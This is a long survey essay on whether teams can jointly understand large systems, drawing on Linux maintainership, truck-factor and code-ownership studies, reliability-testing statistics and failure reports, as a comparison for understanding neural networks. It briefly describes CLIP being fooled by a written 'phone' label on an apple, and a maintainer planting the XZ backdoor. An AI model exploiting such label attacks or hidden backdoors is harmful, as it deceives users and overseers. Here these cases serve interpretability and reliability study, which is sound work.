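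A kernel team passes this test if the file-system and memory maintainers can combine what they know to explain a crash that involves both parts. Boyd's example makes rechecking look like a symptom of poor understanding, yet kernel maintainers routinely review each other's changes. The mechanics' isolation in the second garage seems to harm their shared understanding more than the rechecking does, because a reviewer who discusses a change with its author also learns how their parts interact. Reliance can't guarantee that people are right. The owners of the library's loans and calendar modules could have relied on each other completely and still missed the shared holiday file. Under Boyd's requirement of getting it right, they would then have lacked understanding without any way of knowing it. His account therefore depends on the second condition, that people can check how the parts interact.

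*Collective Understanding* (Delarivière, 2020) defines understanding something as having enough of the relevant abilities. Memorized answers to a few questions don't count, because they fail when someone rephrases the question or asks what would have happened under different conditions. But a group with these abilities understands in its own right only if people can explain or predict its behavior by treating it as a single agent with beliefs, aims and methods, and if that explanation has no simple translation into facts about its members.

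Delarivière illustrates this with several groups that do equally well in the same exam. In one, arbitrarily chosen people, some of them experts, add their own answers to a single exam paper. The result is a patchwork, so nothing is gained by treating this class as one mind. At the other extreme, every inhabitant of a planet plays the role of one neuron in an expert's brain. The planet answers as the expert would, although its inhabitants' own opinions about the exam don't directly affect the answers. He thinks anyone who credits the expert with understanding should credit the planet too. Between these extremes is a class that writes down whatever most of its members believe. Its answers are coherent, but "the class believes" is just shorthand for "most of its members believe".

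Someone could apply Delarivière's test to a kernel team by sending it a hundred unfamiliar questions, such as what would break if the kernel wrote to disk half as often. If each question goes to the owner of one part, who answers it alone, then "the team understands" is mostly shorthand for "the owners understand". If the maintainers have to argue their way to answers that none of them could have given alone, the team's understanding is closer to a collective ability. Delarivière leaves open whether any real group qualifies. The first case may even be better for trust, because people can see whose knowledge each answer depends on. Asking the same questions again after several maintainers have left would also test the third condition, lasting knowledge, by showing whether the team had kept its understanding.

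### Many explanations and no understanding of the whole

Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, rejects the inference from group achievements to group minds. He argues that when people together solve a problem none of them could have solved alone, describing what they did requires only the individual agents, not an additional agent made up of them. Boyd answers a similar objection by arguing that understanding has to belong to someone, so if no mechanic understands how to fix a whole car, the understanding must belong to the garage. But this assumes that an understanding of the whole exists. Someone who agrees with Ludwig can reply that the garage contains several partial understandings and a good routine for combining them. That may be all that a car's owner or a kernel's users need.

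A group can also collect correct explanations without learning how they fit together. Kästner and Crook make this criticism of methods that explain one AI decision at a time in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their example is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the influential part of the image would identify the label but wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Gabriel Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to explain and let people predict similar ones.

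Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers should coordinate their work as biologists do, by breaking a system into functions, locating the parts that carry them out, and then combining the findings into an account of the whole system. This last step corresponds to the second of the four conditions, and people who each explain a separate decision never reach it. However, the CLIP discovery concerns only one mechanism in one network. It is a better local explanation that covers many cases, but it falls well short of the whole-system understanding that Kästner and Crook want.

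### Can scientists trace a climate model's errors to its modules?

Climate models resemble large codebases. Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025) reports that they contain more than a million lines of code and that no individual scientist fully understands how one works. They have modules for the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. These contain sub-models for processes such as cloud formation, which happen on too fine a scale to calculate directly.

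Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to work out how each part of a climate model contributes to the model's successes and failures. The modules keep affecting one another while the model runs, so its output is not a combination of results that each module has reached separately. Programmers also add kludges, inelegant patches that make the current version work. These patches become hard to remove because later parts depend on them.

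Tuning makes this worse. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, explains that scientists adjust the numbers inside a sub-model until the whole model matches observations. Errors in different parts can then cancel out. For example, a model's clouds might reflect 3 units too much energy back into space while its water vapor traps 3 units too much. The model's total is correct, so if a scientist fixes only the clouds, the total becomes wrong by 3 units and the repair looks like a mistake. Lenhard contrasts this with Simon's watchmakers, whose parts fit together in a known way before anyone starts adjusting them. The cloud and water vapor parts may each have an owner and a good interface, but neither owner can judge her part by how well the whole model performs.

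O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that climate scientists regularly trace errors to parts of their models. When new emissions data made one American model too warm, its developers ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and found that the main cause was the way it produced clouds. In an earlier study of 15 models, some implied that the oceans carry heat in the wrong direction across much of the Southern Hemisphere. The researchers suspected the clouds. When they replaced the models' cloud effects with observed ones in their calculation, the direction was correct.

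These cases refute the claim that tracing errors is impossible. Lenhard and Winsberg could respond that nobody knows exactly how much of an error comes from the clouds and how much from their interaction with everything else. O'Loughlin objects that a defender could say this about any diagnosis, so no evidence would ever count against the claim. His point is persuasive for repair, since finding the main cause is usually enough to start fixing an error. It is less helpful for ruling out a failure, which requires knowing the minor causes too.

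O'Loughlin offers another explanation for the failures Lenhard and Winsberg cite from projects that compared many models at once. One project involved 31 modeling groups. Their models differed in many ways, and knowledge of how each group had tuned its model mostly stayed at that group's institution. O'Loughlin argues that the trouble lay less in the code than in the third condition, because the people comparing the models lacked the modelers' knowledge.

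Both arguments apply to neural networks. Training is like tuning every number in a model at once, guided only by the performance of the whole, so Lenhard's reason for doubting that the parts are separable is stronger for networks. But replacing one part's output and rerunning the model is very close to ablation, which researchers can do far more easily on a network than on a simulation of the planet.

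### A proof that nobody had checked from end to end

Mathematicians have relied on collective understanding at a similar scale. In mathematics, a finite group is a finite set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a square. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of them. Roughly a hundred mathematicians published its proof over several decades, in about 15,000 pages.

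Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of this work, announced in 1983 that it was complete, but a colleague's work on one large class, the quasithin groups, was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than a thousand pages. For two decades, other mathematicians had been citing a theorem that nobody had fully proved, and most people further along Hardwig's chain couldn't tell that a link was missing.

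Axiom Math (October 2026), in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, announced a computer-checked proof of the classification. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which completed the proof in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, but the mathematicians had been right about the theorem. Multiplying probabilities along a chain can therefore be too pessimistic, because a minor error in a proof often leaves the conclusion true and can be fixed without changing the rest.

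The classification is strong evidence that people can build something reliable that none of them has checked in full, but it meets the first two conditions unusually well. Each intermediate theorem states exactly what later authors may assume, so it works as an interface, and a computer can check whether its proof is correct. A neural network has no such statements. The computer check also confirms only that the theorem is true, so a mathematician who wants to understand why still has to study the proof.

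### Two kinds of opacity

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency: knowing the algorithm a system follows, knowing how its code carries out that algorithm, and knowing what happened on a particular run, including the data and hardware involved. People can have one kind without the others. In the library program, Anna knows the rule for counting opening days and which lines apply it, but to find out why one reader got a notice last Tuesday, she may also need the holiday file as it was that morning.

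With neural networks, the situation is almost reversed. Researchers can record every activation on a given run, which is more than Linux developers usually have after a crash. They also have the code that multiplies the weights by the activations, but they don't know what algorithm training produced or how the weights carry it out. A full record of each run helps with testing and tracing particular errors. But without knowing the algorithm, people can't state what one part should do for another, which the second condition requires.

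Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), explains why adding people may not close this gap. Large programs are hard to follow because they have many lines, programmers and links between modules. Burrell distinguishes this difficulty from the opacity of machine learning, which comes from a mismatch between mathematical optimization over very many variables and the way people reason. One of her examples is a spam filter that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. A person could read all the weights in an afternoon, but they don't resemble the reasons a person would give for calling a message a scam, such as recognizing the story of a stranger with a fortune to share.

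Juliano's extra humans can share the reading of a large program. They don't help with the spam filter, which one person can read in full but whose numbers are hard to interpret. A large language model is both too large for one person to read and hard to interpret. More people could share the work of explaining it only after someone had found parts that make sense to humans.

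## Field studies of software organizations: who knows what, and whether it affects defects

Burrell assumes that people can share the reading of a large program. Researchers have studied how well they do this by comparing records of who changed which file with the failures that users later reported. Linux is a good place to start because its developers work in public and publish who is responsible for what.

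### How Linux divides the work

On 1 November 2026, shortly before the first test version of Linux 7.4, the kernel's source files contained 41.6 million lines. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports that 31.4 million of these were code and the rest were comments or blank. The total depends heavily on what is counted. *Lines by C vs Rust*, by daroc (2026), an editor at the news site LWN, found 19.2 million lines of C, the kernel's main language, in a version from February. Some of the code is little more than a list. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, reports that definitions for AMD graphics chips made up about a third of the latest changes. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into it, told people to ignore those definitions.

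Version 7.3 of the Linux kernel came out on 18 October 2026. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that it contained 18,765 commits (recorded changes to the code) from 3,021 developers, including 807 first-time contributors. Eight months earlier, *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) reported 2,141 developers, including 333 first-time contributors.

A text file in the source code, called MAINTAINERS, divides the kernel into subsystems. Each entry lists the maintainers, the mailing list for discussing changes, the files it covers, and a status. The status "Orphan" means nobody currently maintains the code. AlgeriaTech puts the number of subsystem maintainers at about 1,000, or roughly 31,000 lines of code each. That is a third of the amount per engineer at a large company, based on Goedecke's figures.

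A developer who has fixed a network driver looks up the driver in this file and emails the patch to its maintainers and mailing list. The developer revises the patch in response to their comments until a maintainer accepts it into the subsystem's own copy of the kernel. A shared copy called linux-next then combines changes from many subsystems, which can reveal conflicts between them. When Torvalds opens the merge window, which lasts about two weeks, the maintainers ask him to merge the changes they have collected. He then publishes a test version roughly every week until he considers the kernel ready.

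Linus Torvalds took 19,671 commits into the Linux kernel during the merge window for version 7.4, or about 1,400 a day. Nobody can study that many changes, so he has to take the maintainers' word for most of them, like the person who prepares releases in Hardwig's chain of experts.

The maintainers are struggling to keep up. The window for version 7.0, earlier in the year, had brought in 12,468 commits. Torvalds attributes the increase mainly to AI tools that find bugs and suggest patches, though he thinks some developers also rushed to get their work into a version they expect to have long-term support. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, reported that his subsystem had merged 632 fixes and 648 other patches for version 7.3. He estimated that a third to a half of the 648 were low-priority changes that seemed to come from AI. "We are completely overwhelmed, of course," he wrote. The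 networking maintainers use several AI models to help with reviews, but Kicinski cautioned that their usefulness is limited.

Contributors are supposed to label patches they wrote with a coding tool. LWN found the label on only 31 commits in version 7.0 and thought many contributors were leaving it off. A maintainer therefore often can't tell whether the person who sent a patch worked it out or only passed it on. If they only passed it on, asking them why the patch is right may not help much.

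### How many people a project can't afford to lose

Most open-source projects depend on far fewer people than Linux does. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, devised a way to compute the truck factor from a project's history. For each file, they give every developer who worked on it a score for authorship:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

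FA is 1 for the developer who created the file and 0 for anyone else. DL is the number of changes the developer being scored made to the file, and AC is the number that other people made. A developer counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the file's highest score.

Suppose Anna created a file and then changed it ten times, while Ben changed it five times. Anna scores 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.640 − 0.321 × ln 6, or about 5.46. Ben scores 3.293 + 0.820 − 0.321 × ln 11, or about 3.34. Ben's score is 61 percent of Anna's, so only Anna counts as an author. Ben would become an author with his ninth change.

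Suppose the library program has ten files. Anna is an author of files 1 to 5, Ben of files 5 to 7, Carla of files 8 and 9, and David of file 10. The algorithm first removes Anna, because she has the most files. Files 1 to 4 then have no author, but file 5 still has Ben, so six of the ten files still have an author. Next the algorithm removes Ben, which leaves only files 8, 9 and 10 with an author. That is less than half, so the algorithm stops and the truck factor is two.

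Avelino and colleagues estimated the truck factor of 133 popular GitHub projects. It was one in 34 percent of the projects and two in another 31 percent. Linux had the highest, at 57 even with its drivers excluded, which is still small for a program with thousands of contributors.

The truck factor can depend heavily on which files people include. For Homebrew, a program that installs other programs, it fell from 250 to two when the researchers left out the thousands of installation recipes.

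The researchers also asked the developers whether the estimates were right. Developers of 84 percent of the projects with a clear answer agreed at least partly that the algorithm had found the main authors. Developers of only 53 percent agreed at least partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble. Most of those who disagreed and gave a reason said somebody else could take over.

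The algorithm counts a recorded change as evidence of knowledge, which it may not be. A developer of the programming language Clojure told the researchers that when code is old enough, even its original author has to approach it almost as if it were new. Someone who submits code from an AI tool may never have understood it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how AI-written code affects measures of expertise and the truck factors that researchers compute from them.

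Nobody wrote a neural network's weights, so no part of the network has an author. The algorithm would therefore stop before removing anyone and return a truck factor of zero.

### After the key developers leave

Two large studies of GitHub nearly supply the success rates missing from Naur and Goedecke's dispute about reviving programs. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, followed 1,932 popular projects. They counted a project as abandoned when every developer in its truck factor had stopped contributing for at least a year while other people's changes continued. An abandoned project survived if at least one new person later contributed enough to enter the truck factor.

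By these definitions, 315 projects (16 percent) lost all their key developers, and 128 of those (41 percent) survived. One successor was enough in 86 percent of the surviving projects. In about half of the surviving projects at least one successor was a newcomer, and in the rest all the successors had contributed before.

Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, most of them much less popular. They found that 89 percent had lost all their key developers at least once, and only 27 percent of those attracted a new one. Part of the gap between 16 and 89 percent may come from a change in method. Avelino and colleagues measured a developer's absence against the latest change to the project, so a project that everybody left at once didn't count as abandoned. Nourry and colleagues measured absence by calendar time, which counts such projects as abandoned.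 Many small projects probably ended because nobody needed them any longer, so their abandonment is weak evidence about whether anyone could have understood the code.

The two studies also differ on which projects recover. Compared with the projects that failed, the survivors were younger and had fewer commits in the first study, but were older and had more commits in the second. These results don't support a simple rule that size or age makes code too hard to take over.

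The survey in the 2019 study is more informative about understanding. Avelino and colleagues heard from 33 people who had taken over an abandoned project, most often because they used the software themselves. Seven people said lack of time had been an obstacle, five had trouble getting permission to change the main copy of the code, and only three mentioned lack of experience. Twelve said that friendly and active owners or members had helped them, and two credited clean, well-designed code.

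The successors did not name documentation among the kinds of help they had. Yet in the 2016 survey, developers asked how a project could survive the loss of its main authors named documentation more than twice as often as anything else. People who had actually taken over a project seem to have relied more on other people, as Naur would have expected.

Goedecke can also find support in these results, since over a hundred popular projects found new key developers. But the survey reached only people who had succeeded, so it missed anyone who gave up because the code made no sense to them. A project also counted as surviving just because a new person made many changes, and the programmers who took over the compiler in Naur's example did that too while its design decayed.

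### Where the knowledge is

LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, used two surveys and eleven interviews to study how developers at Microsoft understood their own code. The developers put great effort into recovering unwritten knowledge by exploring the code and interrupting teammates. They then kept what they had learned only in memory, so the next person had to start again. They found the design documents inadequate for explaining why the code was written as it was. These teams were still working together at a wealthy company, often near the people who wrote the code, so the losses that Naur described can begin before a team breaks up.

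When a team doesn't write its knowledge down, its members need to know whom to ask. In *Coordinating Expertise in Software Development Teams*, Faraj and Sproull (2000) surveyed 69 software teams about whether members knew where to find expertise, recognized when they needed it, and managed to use it. Teams that did this well performed better, even after the researchers controlled for how much expertise each team had. This is evidence for Boyd's view that how members rely on one another affects what a group can do. It is weaker evidence that coordinating expertise causes better performance, because a team whose project is going well may also find it easier to talk.

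*Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems* (Bacchelli) describes a study in which Cataldo and colleagues (2006) used the records of a large project to work out which developers needed to coordinate because one's task depended on another's. In that project, these needs shifted quickly and often crossed team boundaries, and work went faster when the people who needed to coordinate did so. So even if a company draws its team boundaries to match its modules, as Conway's law suggests it will, module owners can't rely on a fixed list of contacts.

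Code review passes on some of this knowledge. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird (2013) studied it at Microsoft by watching and interviewing developers, surveying hundreds of them, and sorting hundreds of review comments by subject. Developers and managers said the main purpose of review was to find defects, but the comments were about defects less often than they expected. Much of the benefit came from spreading knowledge and making people aware of one another's work. The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change under review.

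Sadowski and colleagues (2018) found something similar at Google, where they interviewed 12 people, surveyed 44, and analyzed nine million reviewed changes. Google had introduced code review largely to make developers write code that others could understand. Most changes had a single reviewer.

Review at these companies therefore adds a second person who knows something about each change, which helps with the third condition, lasting knowledge. That reviewer can check how the change interacts with other parts only as well as they understand those parts. Review also depends on an author who can answer questions. A researcher can review a colleague's explanation of a circuit in much the same way, but can't ask anyone why the network has that circuit.

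### Predicting failures from the organization chart

Microsoft's records also let researchers test whether the way people are organized affects how often software fails. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili studied Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code in 3,404 binaries. A binary is a file of compiled code, and is the unit that people own in this study.

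Only a third of the engineers who worked on Windows Vista had contributed code to either of the two previous versions, XP and Server 2003. On average, 31 engineers worked on each binary that Vista inherited from an earlier version, and only two of them had worked on the same binary for Server 2003.

The researchers described each binary with eight numbers: how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had since left the company, how many edits they had made, how far down the organization chart its owner sat, and four measures of how concentrated the work was in one part of the company. The owner was the lowest-ranking manager whose staff had made more than three quarters of the edits. In their example, 32 engineers make 250 edits to a binary, and one manager's staff make 190 of them (76 percent), so that manager is the owner. If the edits had come evenly from three divisions, the owner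 would have been someone near the top of the company who had probably never read the code.

They then fitted a formula that turns the eight numbers, x₁ to x₈, into a probability that the binary is failure-prone:

P = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ), where z = c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₈x₈.

A binary was failure-prone if it had more than a certain number of failures in the six months after Vista's release. The researchers fitted the formula's constants to two thirds of the binaries, tested the formula on the other third, and repeated this with 50 random splits. On average, 87 percent of the binaries that the formula picked out were failure-prone (its precision), and it picked out 84 percent of all the failure-prone ones (its recall).

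For comparison, they built five other models from measures that engineers already used:

| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests run | 83.8% | 54.4% |
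| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Information about who worked on a binary predicted its failures better than information about the code. The model based on test coverage was nearly as precise, but it missed almost half of the failure-prone binaries.

Two of the models compared in the table overlap, because how often people edited the binary is both one of the eight organizational numbers and part of the model based on code changes. The organizational model therefore gets some of its accuracy from the code's history. The test also used other binaries from the same release, so it doesn't show that constants fitted to Vista would work for the next version of Windows or for another company.

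### Does a clear owner prevent defects?

In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues looked more closely at ownership in Vista and its successor, Windows 7. For each binary, they measured the share of changes made by the most active developer and counted the minor contributors, who had each made less than 5 percent of the changes. If one developer makes 60 of the 100 changes to a binary, a second makes 25 and five others make three each, the most active developer's share is 60 percent and there are five minor contributors.

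In both versions of Windows, these measures were related to faults before release and to failures afterwards. Binaries tended to fail more when they had many minor contributors and less when one developer had made a large share of the changes. When the researchers left the minor contributors' work out of the data, their predictions became much worse.

Outsiders who don't understand a component may introduce the faults, but there are other possible explanations. A binary that many others depend on will attract small changes from many teams and also have more ways to fail. The failures could also come first, because a binary that keeps breaking brings in people from elsewhere to fix it. Nobody assigned owners to binaries at random, so the records can't separate these explanations. Even if clear ownership does prevent failures, managers can't easily act on that for units this large, because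 giving every binary one clear owner might mean redesigning the system.

Results from outside Microsoft are weaker. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) compared Vista with two open-source programs, the web browser Firefox and the programming tool Eclipse. Ownership was related to faults in all three, but more strongly in some than in others. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc) then repeated the analysis on seven open-source Java projects, measuring both single files and the larger packages that contain them. The relationship was weak. Even with the most favorable measure, fewer than half of the projects showed a significant correlation, and module size had much more influence on faults than ownership did.

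The truck factor studies suggest one reason for the difference. In a project where one or two people wrote most of the files, nearly every module has the same dominant owner, so ownership can't explain why some modules fail more than others. Vista had several thousand engineers and much more variation in ownership. Its organization was probably also closer to what a company would need to divide up a very large network, so the stronger result is more relevant here. But that result comes from a single company, whose engineers could read and edit each part of the code separately. A network's weights have no record of separate edits that could be used to identify who owns each part.

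All these studies count only faults that somebody noticed. Vista's failure data cover six months of use by millions of people, which is enough to reveal common faults. But a fault that needs a rare combination of events may not have occurred once in that time, and the binary containing it would have counted as reliable. If a company found that networks caused fewer reported failures when each part had a researcher who had studied it closely, it would have a good reason to appoint such researchers. But it couldn't tell from that finding how likely the network is to do something dangerous in a situation that no user has yet produced.

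## Testing statistics and failure reports: what tests and many reviewers miss

Engineers can test for a rare situation before users produce it. The fourth condition requires enough tests, and how many are enough depends a great deal on how much the testers know about the inside of the system.

### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose a librarian who doesn't know how the overdue-notices program works wants to be sure that fewer than one in a million of its notices are wrong. She can only give it loan records and check the notices it produces. Engineers call this black-box testing.

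If the program gets a proportion *p* of notices wrong, each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She wants enough tests that a program with failure rate *p* would pass them all only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost −*p*. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, she needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, and for one in a million she needs about three million. If a test fails and someone repairs the program, she must start counting again, because the repaired program is a different program.

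The tests also have to be a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the program. Testing it on three million loans from October shows nothing about how it will behave at Easter. It also shows little about how the program will behave under attack, because attackers look for inputs that cause failures rather than picking them at random.

Developers of a language model can run three million tests if another program can judge the answers. But if the model handles 100 million requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 100 failures a day. To be 95 percent confident of less than one failure a year on average, the developers would need to run about 110 billion tests without a failure, as many as the requests the model handles in three years.

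### When testing would take a million years

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), applied similar arithmetic to software that people's lives depend on, such as the programs that control aircraft. One requirement they consider is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce that average to 114 years, but a good estimate requires more than one failure.

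Engineers have tried to shorten the wait by recording how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs and then extending the trend. One program that Butler and Finelli discuss failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

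Testing is feasible for some systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. At that test speed, testing a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second is no faster than running it normally, and a popular language model receives inputs even more often.

Later specialists have not overcome this statistical limit. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for critical software but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also recognizes that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

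The argument concerns what testers can demonstrate, and a program may be reliable even if nobody can prove it. Testers can still demonstrate moderate reliability. A company that uses a network to sort its mail may accept one error in ten thousand, and 30,000 tests would support that.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output might make ordinary software very reliable. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three runs in a trillion. Testers could never measure a rate that low directly, but they could calculate it from the failure rate of each version.

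Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another version, which they had checked very thoroughly.

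Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. At the measured failure rates, if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the students had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. They could do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one student forgot one of these cases. They had found the same part of the problem difficult. They hadn't copied from each other, and the specification wasn't the cause.

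The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But Butler and Finelli note that other experiments confirmed the main result. They add that no feasible experiment could show that extremely reliable programs fail independently, because testers would have to wait as long for a joint failure as for any other failure that rare. Voting may still help, but it doesn't justify multiplying the programs' failure rates.

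The same problem limits the benefit of adding code reviewers. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 percent of flaws. If they miss flaws independently, three reviewers together miss 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. But if 10 percent of flaws are too obscure for any reviewer to see, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the rest, one reviewer still misses 20 percent, three miss just over 10 percent, and a hundred still miss at least 10 percent. Juliano's plan to keep adding humans has the same weakness. If they all study a network with the same sparse autoencoder, they will all miss whatever the autoencoder fails to extract.

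Cheap AI-written code has led programmers to try again to improve reliability by voting on the outputs of several versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Versions from a single model may well share more mistakes than programs written by 27 students, because the same weights produced them all.

### Knowing which inputs are alike

Most software engineers never run three million tests and don't need to, because they can read the program's code. Anna's calendar module checks three things about each date: whether it is a Sunday, whether it is a holiday and whether it is a half-day. Somebody who reads the code can see that nothing else about the date affects the result. Every date therefore belongs to one of at most eight groups, and one test from each group can be more useful than thousands of random tests.

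This shortcut relies on several kinds of knowledge. The specification gives the right answer for each test. The branches in the code, where the program chooses what to do, suggest how to group the inputs. Reading the code then confirms that the program treats all the inputs in a group alike. Any of these can be wrong. For example, the shared holiday file could make the program handle two dates differently even though the code seems to treat them the same.

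Much less of this knowledge is available for a neural network. A program can check the answers to some tasks, such as arithmetic. But for most conversations, developers can state only general rules for how a model should behave, and people may disagree about whether an answer follows them.

Branches are even less helpful. The program that runs a network does nearly the same multiplications and additions for every prompt, so a single prompt may run almost all of its code. Testers could instead treat each neuron as a branch that is either active or inactive, but they couldn't test every combination. Even 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and large models have far more neurons than that.

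The remaining option is to read the model's weights, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to promise that it will treat two similar prompts alike. If researchers knew that one circuit handled every request of a certain kind, and that nothing else affected the result, they could learn about all such requests from a few tests of that circuit. This would require separable parts and checkable interactions, so adequate testing depends more on the other conditions than it first appears to. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues similarly that accurate reliability analysis is practical only when a system has few interacting components to consider and their failures affect one another in simple ways.

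Developers can run many identical copies of a neural network at once and repeat a test exactly. Both make black-box testing easier, but neither reduces the number of tests required.

### Heartbleed, CrowdStrike and XZ

Conventional software has specifications, readable code and owners, and it still fails in ways that its tests and reviewers miss. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that much of the web used for encryption. Because OpenSSL didn't check the stated length of a certain kind of message, a stranger could make a server send back pieces of its memory, which might contain passwords. One of the project's main developers had reviewed the faulty change and missed the mistake, and nobody noticed it for two years after its release. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer. Having so few people who know a critical part is dangerous even before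 any of them leave, though the truck factor measures only the risk from departures.

On 19 July 2024 about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, according to Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD*. The cause was an update to CrowdStrike's security program. As CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains, one part of the program defined a new type of detection rule with 21 input fields, while another part supplied only 20 values. Nothing went wrong at first because every rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never read the missing value. The July update included the first rule without a wildcard in that field, so the program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

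CrowdStrike's engineers chose 12 automated test cases to represent how people would use the new rules. All 12 had the wildcard in the last field, so the engineers had grouped together inputs that weren't alike. A separate tool that checked new rules also assumed 21 values. Neither the tests nor this tool exposed the disagreement between the two parts. The company's tools now compare the two numbers when they build the program, and the company releases updates to a few computers before the rest.

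In March 2024 the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund investigated why logins to a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He found a backdoor, a secret way into other people's computers, in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. He caught it before it reached most Linux users. The person who planted it had contributed useful work for about two years and had become one of the project's maintainers. Code ownership didn't help, because one of the people who knew the code best was deceiving everyone else.

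Failure reports like these can show how a kind of failure happens and which safeguards it got past, but not how common it is. Investigators write them after something has gone wrong, and nobody writes about the many neglected libraries that caused no trouble or the mismatched interfaces that a test caught. Without those cases, even a thousand reports couldn't establish how often projects with a single full-time developer fail. A company that assigned parts of a network to different researchers could use the reports to ask what would happen if only one person understood an important part, if two researchers made different assumptions about how their parts interact, or if one of them lied.

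### What AI found in code that people had already reviewed

In 2026, AI systems gave software engineers a new way to see how much they had missed. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave partners access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic itself also reports some flaws to open-source projects and keeps a public list of them. *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, mentions that AI has also found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel.

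The security company VulnCheck follows these numbers. The table combines figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) with the number awaiting repair from Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*:

| Status in early November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
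| Made public in Anthropic's list | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities | 442 |
| Of those 442, known to have been exploited by attackers | 2 |

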